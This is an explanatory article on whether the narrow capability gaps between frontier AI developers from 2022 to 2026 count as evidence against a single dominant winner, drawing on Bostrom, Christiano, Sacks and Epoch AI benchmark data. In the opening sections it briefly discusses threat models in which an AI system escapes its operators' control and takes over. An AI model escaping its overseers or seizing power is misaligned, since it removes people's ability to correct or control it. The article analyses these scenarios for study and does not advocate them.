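# Narrow gaps between leading AI developers, 2022 to 2025, as evidence against a single winner

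## What is a single-leader outcome, and why would narrow gaps count against it?

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. From 2022 to 2025, none of them kept a long lead. When one released a better model, rivals usually matched it within months. Makers of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, were not far behind. The best known is the Chinese company DeepSeek.

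Some people see this record as evidence that no single company, state or AI system will come to dominate the rest. Others answer that it covers only the years when human researchers still did most of the work of improving AI, and that a leader could get far ahead once AI systems do that work themselves. The dispute began before these models existed, in writing about what would happen if someone built a machine far more intelligent than people. Much of its vocabulary comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

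### Singletons, decisive advantages and who might hold them

*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with one decision-making agency at the top. This agency can prevent any threat to its supremacy, from inside or outside, and can control the main features of its domain, such as taxes and the division of territory. The definition is deliberately broad and includes a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, a superintelligent machine that nobody could thwart, and even a moral code that everyone enforced on everyone else. Any of these could solve global coordination problems such as arms races. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that life from Earth would eventually form a singleton, and he did not regard that as bad in itself.

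Narrow gaps between AI developers are evidence about one of the routes he described, in which somebody gets so far ahead in a technology such as AI that nobody else can catch up or resist. Several of the other routes involve no race, so the gaps are not evidence about them. For example, states might build a world government after a catastrophe, or cultures might converge on the same values.

In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom called that position a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead in technology and other resources large enough to allow complete world domination. An actor can have this advantage without using it. Bostrom compares this to the situation of the United States between 1945 and 1949, when it was the only country with atomic bombs. It may have been able to impose a world order by force, but instead it proposed, in the Baruch Plan of 1946, to put nuclear technology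 under an international agency, and Stalin refused. A single-leader outcome is any future in which one company, state or AI system gains a decisive strategic advantage, whether or not it goes on to form a singleton. In a multipolar outcome, several actors keep comparable power and can check one another.

The leader could be a company, a state, or an AI system whose makers have lost control of it. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025), a survey of expert opinion, quotes an Anthropic pitch deck which said that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up later. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues in *The free world must prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, that superintelligence would give a state a decisive military advantage, comparable perhaps only to that of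 nuclear weapons. Amadori and colleagues sort experts partly by whether they expect people to keep control of the AI. Those who hold the "dominance doctrine" expect the first actor with sufficiently advanced AI to overpower all others, while those who hold the "extinction doctrine" largely agree about the speed and power of the technology but expect it to escape its operators.

The same gap can matter a lot for one of these and hardly at all for another. Five companies in one country could be level with each other while the country was far ahead of every other country. A company's lead could pass to its government, since Bostrom expected states to nationalise any project on their territory that they thought was close to success. Close competition between companies may do little to prevent a takeover by AI systems. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom granted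 that tighter competition makes one system less likely to get far ahead, but pointed out that AIs built from one template might all contain the same flaw. He added that competition among modern humans did little to help the other hominid species that once lived alongside them.

### Bostrom's argument from gaps

In chapter 5 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom asked whether one AI project could get far enough ahead to dictate the future. *Superintelligence 7* (Katja Grace, 2014), part of an online reading group on the book, summarizes his reasoning. A project gains a decisive strategic advantage if it is far enough ahead of the next project in capability. The faster the takeoff, meaning the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it, the bigger that gap. By this reasoning, whether a project gains the advantage depends on how long its head start is compared with the takeoff.

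Suppose the head start is four months. If takeoff lasts three weeks, the leader finishes before the runner-up begins, and for a while no rival has anything comparable. If takeoff lasts ten years at a steady pace, the runner-up passes through the same stages four months later, and the leader's advantage is probably never overwhelming. Bostrom counted a takeoff of hours, days or weeks as fast and one of many years or decades as slow. For takeoffs in between, he thought a single leader could easily emerge or fail to emerge.

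To gauge the likely size of the head start, he looked at six technologies that the United States and the Soviet Union both treated as strategically important, and estimated very roughly how long the second country took to follow the first.

| Technology | Approximate gap |
|---|---|
| Fission bomb | 49 months |
| Fusion bomb | 36 months |
| Satellite launch | 4 months |
| Human spaceflight | 1 month |
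| Intercontinental ballistic missile | 4 months |
| Missile with several independently targeted warheads | 60 months |

He thought lags of a few months to a few years were typical, which is longer than a fast takeoff and shorter than a slow one. The followers often had help. Carl Shulman (2011) had used the nuclear case in an earlier version of the argument. He noted that the Soviet test of 1949 drew on extensive espionage and the British test of 1952 on formal participation in the Manhattan Project, yet the delays still ran to years. He worried about an intelligence explosion, a takeoff in which AI-driven research compresses years of progress into months or less. If the speed-up were large, gaps like the nuclear ones would let the leading power make its monopoly permanent, while spending far less money and losing far fewer lives than the United States would have to keep its nuclear monopoly.

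Bostrom acknowledged that leads can shrink because rivals copy ideas and proof that something works encourages others to try it. But he thought these effects might not grow with the size of the lead. A follower too far behind may no longer be able to absorb the leader's work, and a leader far enough ahead may be able to stop its leaks or sabotage competitors. An AI system that ran its own development would have no disgruntled employees for a competitor to poach. He also warned that an accelerating takeoff would widen the gap between two projects even while both were under way.

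Bostrom's argument starts from leads of months. The gap of a few months between AI developers in 2025 shows that AI resembles the closer Cold War races, but it does not by itself weaken his conclusion. To weaken it, one would also need to show that takeoff will be slow, or that something will stop a leader from turning a few months' lead into a much larger one.

### Christiano's reply

Grace printed her summary alongside a dissent by Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, who argued that new technologies normally spread through the whole world, or at least through a country or a wartime coalition. A small group with a better tool will still do further research more slowly than everybody else combined, unless the tool is good enough to make up for the difference in size. The group will usually sell or lease the technology, because it is worth more when more people use it. In war, sharing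 can arm the enemy, but Christiano still expected coalitions to share until at most a handful of factions remained. Anyone who predicts a decisive strategic advantage from AI therefore has to explain why AI is unusual.

The candidate explanation was a sudden jump in productivity. Christiano estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold increase to outcompete the rest of the world. That would make the team's work equivalent to $10 trillion of spending, and he noted in the discussion below the post that even this would be only a modest fraction of world output. A 1,000-fold increase would leave the team smaller than the world's militaries. He found such a jump conceivable but unlikely.

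One participant, diegocaleiro, thought the requirement was too strong, because a project need not outproduce the world if it can overpower the armies that matter, and it might steal what it cannot make. Christiano replied that AI looked better suited to production than to war, and that a dominant firm was more likely to have its assets confiscated than to get away with taking other people's. But he agreed with Bostrom that a project whose capability grew quickly enough could end up dominating everyone else, especially if most of the world had not seen it coming. He gave the example of a company with 0.01% of the world's resources, which could find itself with 90% if AI research abruptly became the most important resource. He saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional "short of rapid changes."

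His expectation about trade has held up well, since frontier developers mostly sold access to their models from 2022 to 2025. The 10,000-fold figure has held up less well because it depends on the size of the team. A developer that spends $100 billion a year needs only a 100-fold increase to reach the same $10 trillion, and the largest developers passed $1 billion a year long ago. The remaining disagreement between Christiano and Bostrom is mainly about how likely an abrupt jump is. Grace noticed the same thing about sceptics in general, who often reject the idea that one project will dictate the future because they already reject a takeoff of less than a month.

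### The record as an argument

On 9 August 2025 David Sacks, the White House special adviser for AI and crypto, argued on X that events had disproved "Doomer narratives", which had predicted that the leading model would improve itself, leave the others far behind and quickly become a godlike superintelligence. Instead, he wrote, the leading models were "clustering around similar performance benchmarks". He added that companies kept leapfrogging one another, which should be impossible if one of them had achieved a rapid takeoff, and that models were specialising, some in coding or mathematics and others in personality. Axios, in *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025), took the main point to be that fear of one model dominating all others now looked far-fetched. The economist Tyler Cowen reprinted the post with approval on the blog Marginal Revolution as *David Sacks is correct* (2025).

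Sacks counted five major American companies competing at the frontier and said open-source models offered 80–90% of the capability at 10–20% of the cost. He quoted the investor Balaji Srinivasan, who expected a balance of power between combinations of humans and AI rather than a single dominant system. Sacks cautioned that the race was dynamic and the situation could change, and that the market might still shrink to a few players once the investment boom ended.

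The leapfrogging is Sacks's best evidence. Close scores on one day are compatible with a leader who is about to pull away. Repeated changes of place are harder to explain that way, because they show that having the best model did not, in those years, help a developer enough in building the next one to stay ahead. Specialisation is weaker evidence, since a developer might need to excel only at AI research to become the single leader. All five companies Sacks cites were American, and he welcomed their rivalry partly because it "helps America win the AI race", so his evidence counts against a single leading company but not against a single leading state.

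Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a long-running newsletter on AI, responded to claims of this kind in *Yes, AI continues to make rapid progress*, which named Sacks. He compared the people making them to someone who heard in November 2019 that Covid was probably coming, then called it a false alarm in February 2020 because nobody they knew had caught it. He also objected that people who call artificial general intelligence "disproven" often mean, when pressed, only that it will not arrive within some very short window, yet they shape policy as though it were decades away.

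The Covid comparison works only if the predicted takeoff was not yet due, and at least one prominent forecast did not expect it until later. The AI Futures Project's scenario of very rapid takeoff, *AI 2027*, came out in April 2025, four months before Sacks's post. In it, a fictional leading company's rivals trail by three to nine months. By early 2026, several public models, including an open-weight one, have matched or passed the leader's previous public model, and in mid-2026 the best Chinese developer is about six months behind. The effects of AI-accelerated research start to compound in 2027. Because the scenario includes clustering in 2025, the clustering seen that year can hardly refute the forecast.

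In the 2014 discussion, Grace had made a related observation about the period before what Bostrom called "crossover", the point at which an AI system contributes more to its own improvement than everyone outside it does. Before crossover, Grace wrote, most of the improvement comes from the rest of the world, which suggests that the rest of the world is improving about as fast. People who expect a single leader and people who expect a multipolar outcome should therefore both expect narrow gaps up to that point, so observing them does little to decide between the two views.

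Narrow gaps can still count against other accounts of how a single leader could emerge. Bostrom would not rule out a small team, or even a lone hacker, finding the last missing idea and overtaking everyone. The economist Robin Hanson, whom Grace quotes, had doubted that such ideas exist, because in nine years as an AI researcher he never saw one architecture make a huge difference compared with other reasonable choices. The years from 2022 to 2025 look much more like Hanson's account.

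To get from close scores to no single winner, one needs four premises:

1. The leading developers really were close, in the capabilities that matter.
2. Whatever allowed followers to catch up will keep working, including when AI systems do most AI research.
3. A lead of a few months will remain too short to exploit.
4. Actors with comparable AI can check one another, so that none of them gains power over the rest by other means, such as more computing power or a stronger army.

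Sacks argued that the leading developers were close together and mostly assumed the other premises. Christiano, in reply, gave reasons to expect diffusion to continue. Bostrom can accept that the developers are close and still deny that a lead of a few months will always be too short to produce a single leader. If any of the four premises is false, the inference fails, though its conclusion might still be true for another reason. For example, if even a very large lead in AI did not bring power over other people, there would be no single leader however wide the gaps became.

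### How to measure a lead

There are two common ways to measure how far a follower is behind the leader. The time lag is how many months after the leader the follower reaches the same capability level. The score gap is the difference in measured capability on a given date. On a graph with two rising curves, the score gap is the vertical distance between them and the lag is the horizontal distance, which is how *How far do open weights trail the frontier?* presents it. If L(t) is the leader's score at time t and F(t) is the follower's, the score gap is L(t) − F(t), and the time lag is the τ for which L(t − τ) = F(t). When the leader improves at a steady rate of g points a year, the score gap equals g times τ, with τ in years.

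A single benchmark can't distinguish between the best models once they all score near 100%. The research group Epoch AI therefore combines 41 benchmarks into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It estimates how hard each benchmark is by comparing models tested on several of the same benchmarks, and a model scores higher by doing well on the harder ones. The scale has no maximum, and its units are arbitrary. Epoch AI set Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150. The scale is meant to be linear, so that a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150.

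When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon, which is the length of tasks, measured in human working time, that a model can complete with a given reliability. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI. At that pace, a 7-point gap equals about half a year of progress.

Gaps measured in time and in capability do not always agree. Epoch AI found that in the first months of 2026 the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months and an average of 8 points, about the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. At 14 points a year, an 8-point gain should take almost seven months. A frontier that moves in jumps, or that has recently sped up, would produce this mismatch. A follower can therefore keep the same time lag and still lose ground in capability,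 so "four months behind" may understate the gap. If the launch-time rule of thumb still held, 8 points would mean tasks about three times as long.

Since 2023, every model at the ECI frontier has come from the United States. Epoch AI puts the average Chinese lag over that period at seven months, but the lag has ranged from four to 14 months.

The index has the same faults as its benchmarks. Developers can tune a model to do well on particular tests, and Epoch AI cites some evidence that makers of open-weight models do this more aggressively. If so, the true gap between open and closed models is wider than the gap in their scores. Highly specialised models can also get a low ECI despite being very capable in their own field. This limits what the index can show about a single leader, because a model that was outstanding at AI research but ordinary at everything else might not rank as one.

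## How close were the leading companies to one another, and do their public models show it?

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. For most of the following year, no other company had a model as good. After that, the closed developers, which do not release their models' parameters, caught up with one another much faster. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* is accompanied by Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) scores for well over a hundred models up to December 2025, which show when they did so.

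### GPT-4's year in front

GPT-4 has an ECI score of 125.8. Anthropic's Claude 2, released in July 2023, scored 119.2, about the same as GPT-3.5, the older OpenAI model that ChatGPT first used. Claude 2.1, released four months later, scored no higher. Anthropic matched GPT-4 on 29 February 2024 with Claude 3 Opus (126.6), eleven and a half months after GPT-4's release. Google took 14 months, but its Gemini 1.5 Pro scored well above GPT-4, at 132.3.

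The score gap and the time lag are consistent here. Epoch AI found that progress at the frontier sped up by about 90% in April 2024. If the frontier has advanced 14 points a year since then, it advanced roughly 7 points a year before. At that earlier pace, the 6.6 points between Claude 2 and GPT-4, which was ahead, represent about eleven months of progress.

In January 2024, the record showed one company alone in the lead for the previous ten months. The short lags that Sacks and others cite come almost entirely from after that date.

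### Reasoning models and the lead in 2025

OpenAI next pulled ahead on 12 September 2024, when it released o1-preview, the first reasoning model. Developers train reasoning models to work through a problem at length before answering. The full o1 followed in December, then o3 and GPT-5 in 2025. For each of these, and for GPT-4, the table lists the first model from another closed developer to reach the same ECI score.

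| OpenAI model | Released | First match | Released | Time lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (125.8) | 14 March 2023 | Claude 3 Opus, Anthropic (126.6) | 29 February 2024 | 11.6 months |
| o1-preview (135.2) | 12 September 2024 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, Google (135.9) | 21 January 2025 | 4.3 months |
| o1 (142.3) | 17 December 2024 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google (144.0) | 9 April 2025 | 3.7 months |
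| o3 (146.8) | 16 April 2025 | Grok 4, xAI (147.4) | 9 July 2025 | 2.8 months |
| GPT-5 (150.0) | 7 August 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro, Google (154.0) | 18 November 2025 | 3.4 months |

The lags in time fell by about two-thirds. The gap in capability shrank less, because the frontier was moving about twice as fast. At the pace of progress at the time, GPT-4's lead equaled about 7 points, and GPT-5's equaled about 4.

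These times are for the quickest rival, and a typical rival took longer. Anthropic took five months to pass o1, with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It came within half a point of o3 in September and passed it in November with Claude Opus 4.5, seven months after o3 appeared. A rival caught up within months with every OpenAI model in the table except GPT-4, but it was not always the same rival, and no competitor kept up throughout.

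The lead also changed hands less often than talk of leapfrogging suggests. By the ECI, OpenAI had the best model from September 2024 until Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025, apart from one week in April 2025 between Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3. When Sacks wrote his post in August 2025, OpenAI had been first for almost eleven months. But its margin was small. GPT-5 scored 2.6 points higher than Grok 4, the best model from any other company, a gap of about two months of progress.

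Differences of that size are within measurement error. Epoch AI's confidence interval for Gemini 3 Pro runs from 151.5 to 158.4, and the one for GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released three weeks later, runs from 149.0 to 157.0. The intervals for older models are wider, and Claude 3 Opus counts as matching GPT-4 by a margin of less than a point. The table could easily be off by a model or two, which would change its dates. Measurement error is much less likely to hide a one-year gap between the models released in 2025, because the frontier would have moved 14 points in that time.

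### What voters could tell apart

The AI Index, a yearly report from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI), also tracks the gaps between top models, but by popular vote. Visitors to the Chatbot Arena website ask two anonymous models a question and pick the better answer, and the site turns their votes into Elo ratings, as used in chess. According to Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance*, a chapter of the 2025 edition, the gap between the first and tenth models fell from 11.9% to 5.4% within a year, and the gap between the first and second fell from 4.9% to 0.7%. Reporting on that edition, Scientific American (2025) wrote that "no one firm is pulling ahead."

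An Elo gap is more meaningful in points than as a percentage, because the scale has no natural zero. Adding 1,000 points to every model's rating would shrink all the percentages without changing any result. Under the standard Elo formula, a model that is D points ahead should win 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)) of the votes against the other model.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* lists March 2026 ratings of 1,503 for Anthropic, 1,495 for xAI, 1,494 for Google, 1,481 for OpenAI, 1,449 for Alibaba and 1,424 for DeepSeek. Anthropic led xAI by 8 points, or 0.5%. Its 22-point lead over OpenAI means its model should beat OpenAI's in 53% of votes.

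The model rated 79 points above DeepSeek's should win only 61% of Arena votes between the two. A model that is clearly behind still wins nearly two votes in five, probably because many of the questions are easy enough for either model to answer well. The Arena is therefore a weak test of who could pull ahead in AI research, where the hard questions matter most. The 2025 figures also rank models rather than companies. One company can hold several of the top ten places, so a narrow gap between first and tenth does not mean that ten companies were close.

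### Companies that fell back

Far fewer than ten companies were close to the lead. At the end of 2025, the best models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were within about 4 points of one another on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and xAI's Grok 4 was 2.5 points below the lowest of the three. Mistral was 19 points behind Google, and Meta was 21 points behind, or about a year and a half of progress at the recent pace.

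Meta had been much closer in July 2024, when it released Llama 3.1-405B, which scored 127.7, less than 5 points below the best model of the time. Llama 4 Maverick, released in April 2025, scored 132.7, almost 10 points below o1. Eleven days later, the release of o3 widened the gap to 14 points. Meta spent heavily and had been publishing competitive models for two years, but this was not enough to keep it near the front.

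A company that falls behind can catch up again. In October 2026, Meta's Muse Wonder scored above the newest models from Google and xAI on a test of office work run by Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm.

Still, Meta's case shows a weakness in using a small gap between first and second place as evidence against a single winner. If companies drop out one by one, those still at the front will look close to each other until only one is left. The number of companies that can reach the front is better evidence. Since GPT-4 was released, only OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have held first place on the ECI.

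### The lead in 2026

The leapfrogging that Sacks described in 2025 is easier to find in 2026. Artificial Analysis combines about ten benchmarks into one score, the Intelligence Index. In February, Google led with 57 points, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at 53 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 at 51, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*. By April the three companies shared first place, according to *Gemini 4 Carbon能给谷歌挽尊吗？* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site Huxiu.

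Google then fell behind OpenAI and Anthropic, releasing nothing above its cheaper Flash class for more than seven months. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, and Artificial Analysis (2026) placed it nearly 5 points ahead of any other company's best model. On the ECI, it led GPT-5.5 Pro by one point, 161 to 160. ProPakistani, a news site, noted that Anthropic had not led that index since Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024.

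Anthropic and OpenAI released their next models two days apart, Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September and GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Le Recul's *GPT-6 Astra vs Fable 5.1* (2026), from a French comparison site, found that most write-ups put Fable 5.1 ahead by 66 to 61 because they used an outdated version of the Intelligence Index. On the current version, both models scored 53. Epoch AI put GPT-6 Astra slightly ahead, at 166 to 164, but Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* showed that the order depended on the subject. GPT-6 Astra set a record in mathematics, while Fable 5.1 scored 3 points higher in software engineering.

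On 30 September, Google's Gemini 4 Argon also scored 53, which was 23 points more than Gemini 3.1 Pro scored on the same version, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). Gemini 4 Carbon took first place with 59 on 28 October, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). Huxiu put its lead over Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra at 1 or 2 points.

Google held first place for less than two weeks. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and *The Epoch Brief - November 11, 2026* (Epoch AI, November 2026) gave it a record ECI score of 174, 5 points above GPT-6 Astra. At 14 points a year, that is a lead of about four months. OpenAI closed it in about a week with GPT-6.2 Astra, which roughly tied with Fable 5.2 at the top of the ECI, according to Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026). Hong also tried both models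 on real tasks from Epoch AI's office, and neither met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. On the Intelligence Index, Fable 5.2 was first and GPT-6.2 Astra second on 18 November. Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) reported that Google's next model, Gemini 4 Neon, was third with 61.

Google had been far behind in August, but it was first in October and third in November. This is the best evidence in the record that a lead was not self-reinforcing, at least among released models. However, Google is an unusual follower because it has its own chips, data centres and advertising profits, so its recovery is weak evidence that a smaller company could do the same.

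The choice of tests can create or remove a gap as large as the ones between companies. GPT-6 Astra's ECI score rose from 166 to 169 between September and November, although it was the same model. Astra had also tied with Gemini 4 Argon on the Intelligence Index, but in late October it was 7 or 8 points ahead, apparently because the index had changed. That lead is inferred from Carbon's score, which was 9 points above Argon's and 1 or 2 above Astra's.

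Harder tests tend to spread the models out. On 1 November 2026, the research firm SemiAnalysis launched GDPx, a test with 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, biology, finance and AI research itself. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports scores of 19.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 16.4% for Fable 5.2 and 10.9% for Gemini 4 Carbon, Google's best model. Neon scores slightly lower than Carbon. Kan and colleagues conclude that Google is still "decisively behind" in almost every field they tested. They think the overall scores, if anything, understate how far behind Google is, because the safety filters on the OpenAI and Anthropic models block some tasks in biology and cybersecurity.

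That is a large score gap, but the time lag may be short. When GDPx launched, the best model on it, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 12%. Google's models were about a point below that top score less than four weeks later. When the top score can rise by more than half in a month, a company can be weeks behind and still have little more than half the leader's score.

### Could the real lead be hidden?

All of these comparisons use models that companies released or showed to testers. If a company kept its best model to itself, it would look closer to its rivals than it is.

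The effect of release delays on the apparent lag between two companies depends on the difference between their delays. Suppose the leader reaches some level of capability at time a and releases it after a delay of d₁, while the follower reaches the same level at time b and releases it after d₂. The true lag is b − a. The lag that outsiders see is (b + d₂) − (a + d₁), which equals the true lag plus d₂ − d₁. If the delays are equal, released models show the true lag, however long the delays are. Released models understate the lag only if the leader waits longer than the follower, and then by d₁ − d₂.

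A leader has reasons to wait longer before releasing a model. It has more to lose if others copy its work, and if the model is dangerous, it may be the first to find out. A follower under pressure to win back customers will usually release as soon as it can.

Before ChatGPT, companies commonly kept models private. In January 2022 the highest ECI score belonged to Megatron-Turing NLG, which Microsoft and Nvidia never released. It scored 110, against 105 for OpenAI's InstructGPT, which customers could use. DeepMind and Google likewise kept Gopher, Chinchilla and PaLM private. Someone who looked only at products would have misjudged the order, though the scores from that time are very uncertain. The companies with private models gained little from their hidden lead, since by the middle of March OpenAI had GPT-3.5, which scored higher than all of those models, and the companies were behind throughout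 2023. They had also published papers on the models, so their rivals knew roughly what was possible, whereas companies disclose much less today.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview is the clearest recent case of a hidden lead. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported on 29 March that Anthropic was privately warning senior US officials about an unreleased model. In an unpublished blog post obtained by Fortune, Anthropic called the model "far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities." Anthropic announced it on 7 April but gave it only to selected organisations, so they could find and fix weaknesses in their software before attackers had anything similar.

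Outside testers mostly confirmed the claim. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the British government's AI Security Institute called the model a step up over earlier frontier models, with the clearest gains in simulated multi-step attacks. In one simulated network, Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts, and no other model had completed it.

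In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into a version of the ECI. Most of them measure how well a model can exploit a known flaw, for instance by finding inputs that let an attacker run code on someone else's computer. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months.

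OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the closest rival to the model seven months ahead of the trend, was itself about three months ahead, with an interval of one to five months. The best estimate of the gap between the two models is therefore four months of progress, though their intervals overlap.

Epoch AI also explained that some people had seen no gap because they used results from an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5, or benchmarks on which both models scored near the maximum. Only newer, harder tests, such as ExploitBench and ExploitGym, showed a gap. Thus most of Anthropic's lead appeared between two internal versions of one model, before anyone outside the company could have measured it.

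It is less clear whether Mythos Preview was also much better at finding unknown flaws. Across 21 large organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities on record rose to 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million of free use, so people were also searching much harder. In curl, heavily checked software that other AI tools had already examined, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

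Outside cybersecurity, the lead seems to have been small. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos #3*, reports an estimate by the writer Ramez Naam that put the model only slightly ahead of OpenAI's on the ECI. By that estimate, Anthropic had mostly been catching up. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt disputed whether the comparison meant anything, but the later scores fit Naam's reading better. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June as the first public model of the same class, beat GPT-5.5 Pro by one point.

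OpenAI had caught up on at least one of the new tests by September. Its announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, which asks a model to attack 41 real flaws in the software Chrome uses to run web pages. That is the maximum score, so GPT-6 Astra at least equalled Anthropic's Mythos Preview, announced slightly less than five months earlier. OpenAI may have done so sooner with an unreleased model, and one benchmark cannot show whether it had caught up in cybersecurity as a whole. But a lag of at most five months fits well with the four months that Epoch AI's figures imply.

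Mythos Preview shows that a company's public models can understate its lead, and gives some idea of how much. Seventy-two days passed between the Axios report and the public release of Fable 5. If OpenAI had released its own models without delay, judging Anthropic by its public models during that time would have understated its lead by two to three months, or somewhat more if the model had been working for some time before the report. That is a lot compared with the lags of three or four months in the 2025 record. An apparent tie could therefore be a lead of about three months, but not of years.

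### Two refutations in the same month

Later in 2026, the strongest unreleased models of OpenAI and Anthropic passed the same very difficult test within weeks of each other. The problem was the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a central assumption of theoretical computer science. It concerns 3-SAT, the task of deciding whether a logical formula built from three-term clauses can be true. The hypothesis was that the worst-case time for any method of solving 3-SAT grows exponentially with the number of variables n, and is at least 2^(cn) for some constant c above zero.

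On 26 October 2026, OpenAI published its AI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, along with a computer-checked proof (Lance Fortnow, *The Exponential Time Refutation*, October 2026). Anthropic posted its own refutation in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026), which reports that an internal Claude model found the core of the method on 16 October with no human input. That was ten days before OpenAI's publication, so Anthropic's model cannot have copied the published proof.

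Computer scientists had relied on the hypothesis for about 25 years. If one company's best model had been a year ahead of the other's, it would probably have reached the result well before October, provided the company had tried. The two companies reached it at almost the same time, which is good evidence that their strongest internal models were close. Public rankings cannot provide this evidence because they don't include internal models.

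It is still only one problem. Solving it shows that both models were good enough, but not by how much, and one company may have needed far more computing power than the other. Both may also have started on the problem at the same time for a shared reason, such as a recent idea in the field or a rumour that the other was working on it. The coincidence is also not evidence about Google or xAI, whose internal models might have been far behind or used on something else.

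### What outsiders cannot see

Companies now often split one model into a public version and a stronger or less guarded one. *Anthropic opens Fable 5.2 as checkable proof reshapes trust* (Linford, 2026) reports that Anthropic released Fable 5.2 to all paying customers but kept the less restricted Mythos 5.2 for approved groups. Google first opened Gemini 4 Carbon only to selected users. Independent testers usually get the public version, and its safeguards can interfere with the test. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 sent about 8% of the tasks in the Intelligence Index to an older, weaker model, so its score partly reflected that model's performance. Outside testers could not test its counterpart, Mythos 5, in the same way.

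Other models have no public version when their results appear. *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles* (Linford, 2026) reports that in early November a research system built on an unreleased Anthropic model proved a conjecture about quantum computing that had been open since 2008. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 a few days later. That may have been the model used in the proof, or Anthropic may have had a better one it had not released.

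Outsiders also rarely learn when a company first reached a given capability, and the true lag depends on that date. They know about the early version of Mythos Preview only because Anthropic let others test it. They cannot see what share of its computing power a company gives to its best internal model, or how much of the company's own research that model does. Two companies with equal public models could differ greatly in both, and *AI 2027* predicts that a small lead will start to grow through this internal use.

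## How far behind were open-weight and Chinese models?

The lag of open-weight models measures how long the rest of the world waits for a model as good as the leading developers' models. Since the second half of 2024, it has also been a fair measure of how far China is behind, because nearly all the best open-weight models have come from Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.ai, which publish most of their strongest work. Before that, the best open-weight models were usually Meta's, and Chinese developers trailed further behind.

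Estimates of the lag range from two months to ten, and sometimes differ by half a year for the same model.

### Sixteen months after GPT-4

Meta released Llama 3.1-405B on 23 July 2024, sixteen months after GPT-4, and it scored about 2 points higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI's October 2025 study of the lag counts GPT-4 as matched two months earlier by DeepSeek-V2, which scored 125 to GPT-4's 126, because it treats a difference that is not statistically significant as a match. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* (2025), which uses a set of unusual machine-learning tasks called WeirdML, also found that open models took more than a year to match GPT-4, even though it measures from June 2023, the date of the oldest version of GPT-4 that could run the test.

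Llama 3.1-405B was level with the frontier when it came out, rather than sixteen months behind. Epoch AI rated it on a par with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best closed model at the time, which was one month old. The best open and closed models stayed level until OpenAI's first reasoning models appeared in September.

Both figures are right, because the best closed models had improved little since GPT-4. According to *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), an analysis from SemiAnalysis, OpenAI built GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o to make GPT-4 cheaper and faster rather than smarter. GPT-4's lead over open-weight models lasted sixteen months, but in July 2024 the most recent closed model that was no better than the best open-weight one was only a month old. People who disagree about the lag are often answering different questions like these.

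### DeepSeek-V3 and R1

DeepSeek, which grew out of a Chinese hedge fund, published V3 on 26 December 2024. V3 uses about 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each piece of text, a design called mixture of experts. Cloutier and colleagues compared it with closed models on four tests typical of the time. They scaled the scores so that the best on each test was 100, then averaged them. V3 averaged 94.1, and GPT-4o, by then seven months old, averaged 95.5.

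DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model like OpenAI's o1, on 20 January 2025. It made R1 by training V3 further with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for reaching correct answers. OpenAI had hidden most of o1's reasoning and said little about its training. DeepSeek published R1's parameters under a licence that allows commercial use, a paper explaining the method, and several smaller distilled versions.

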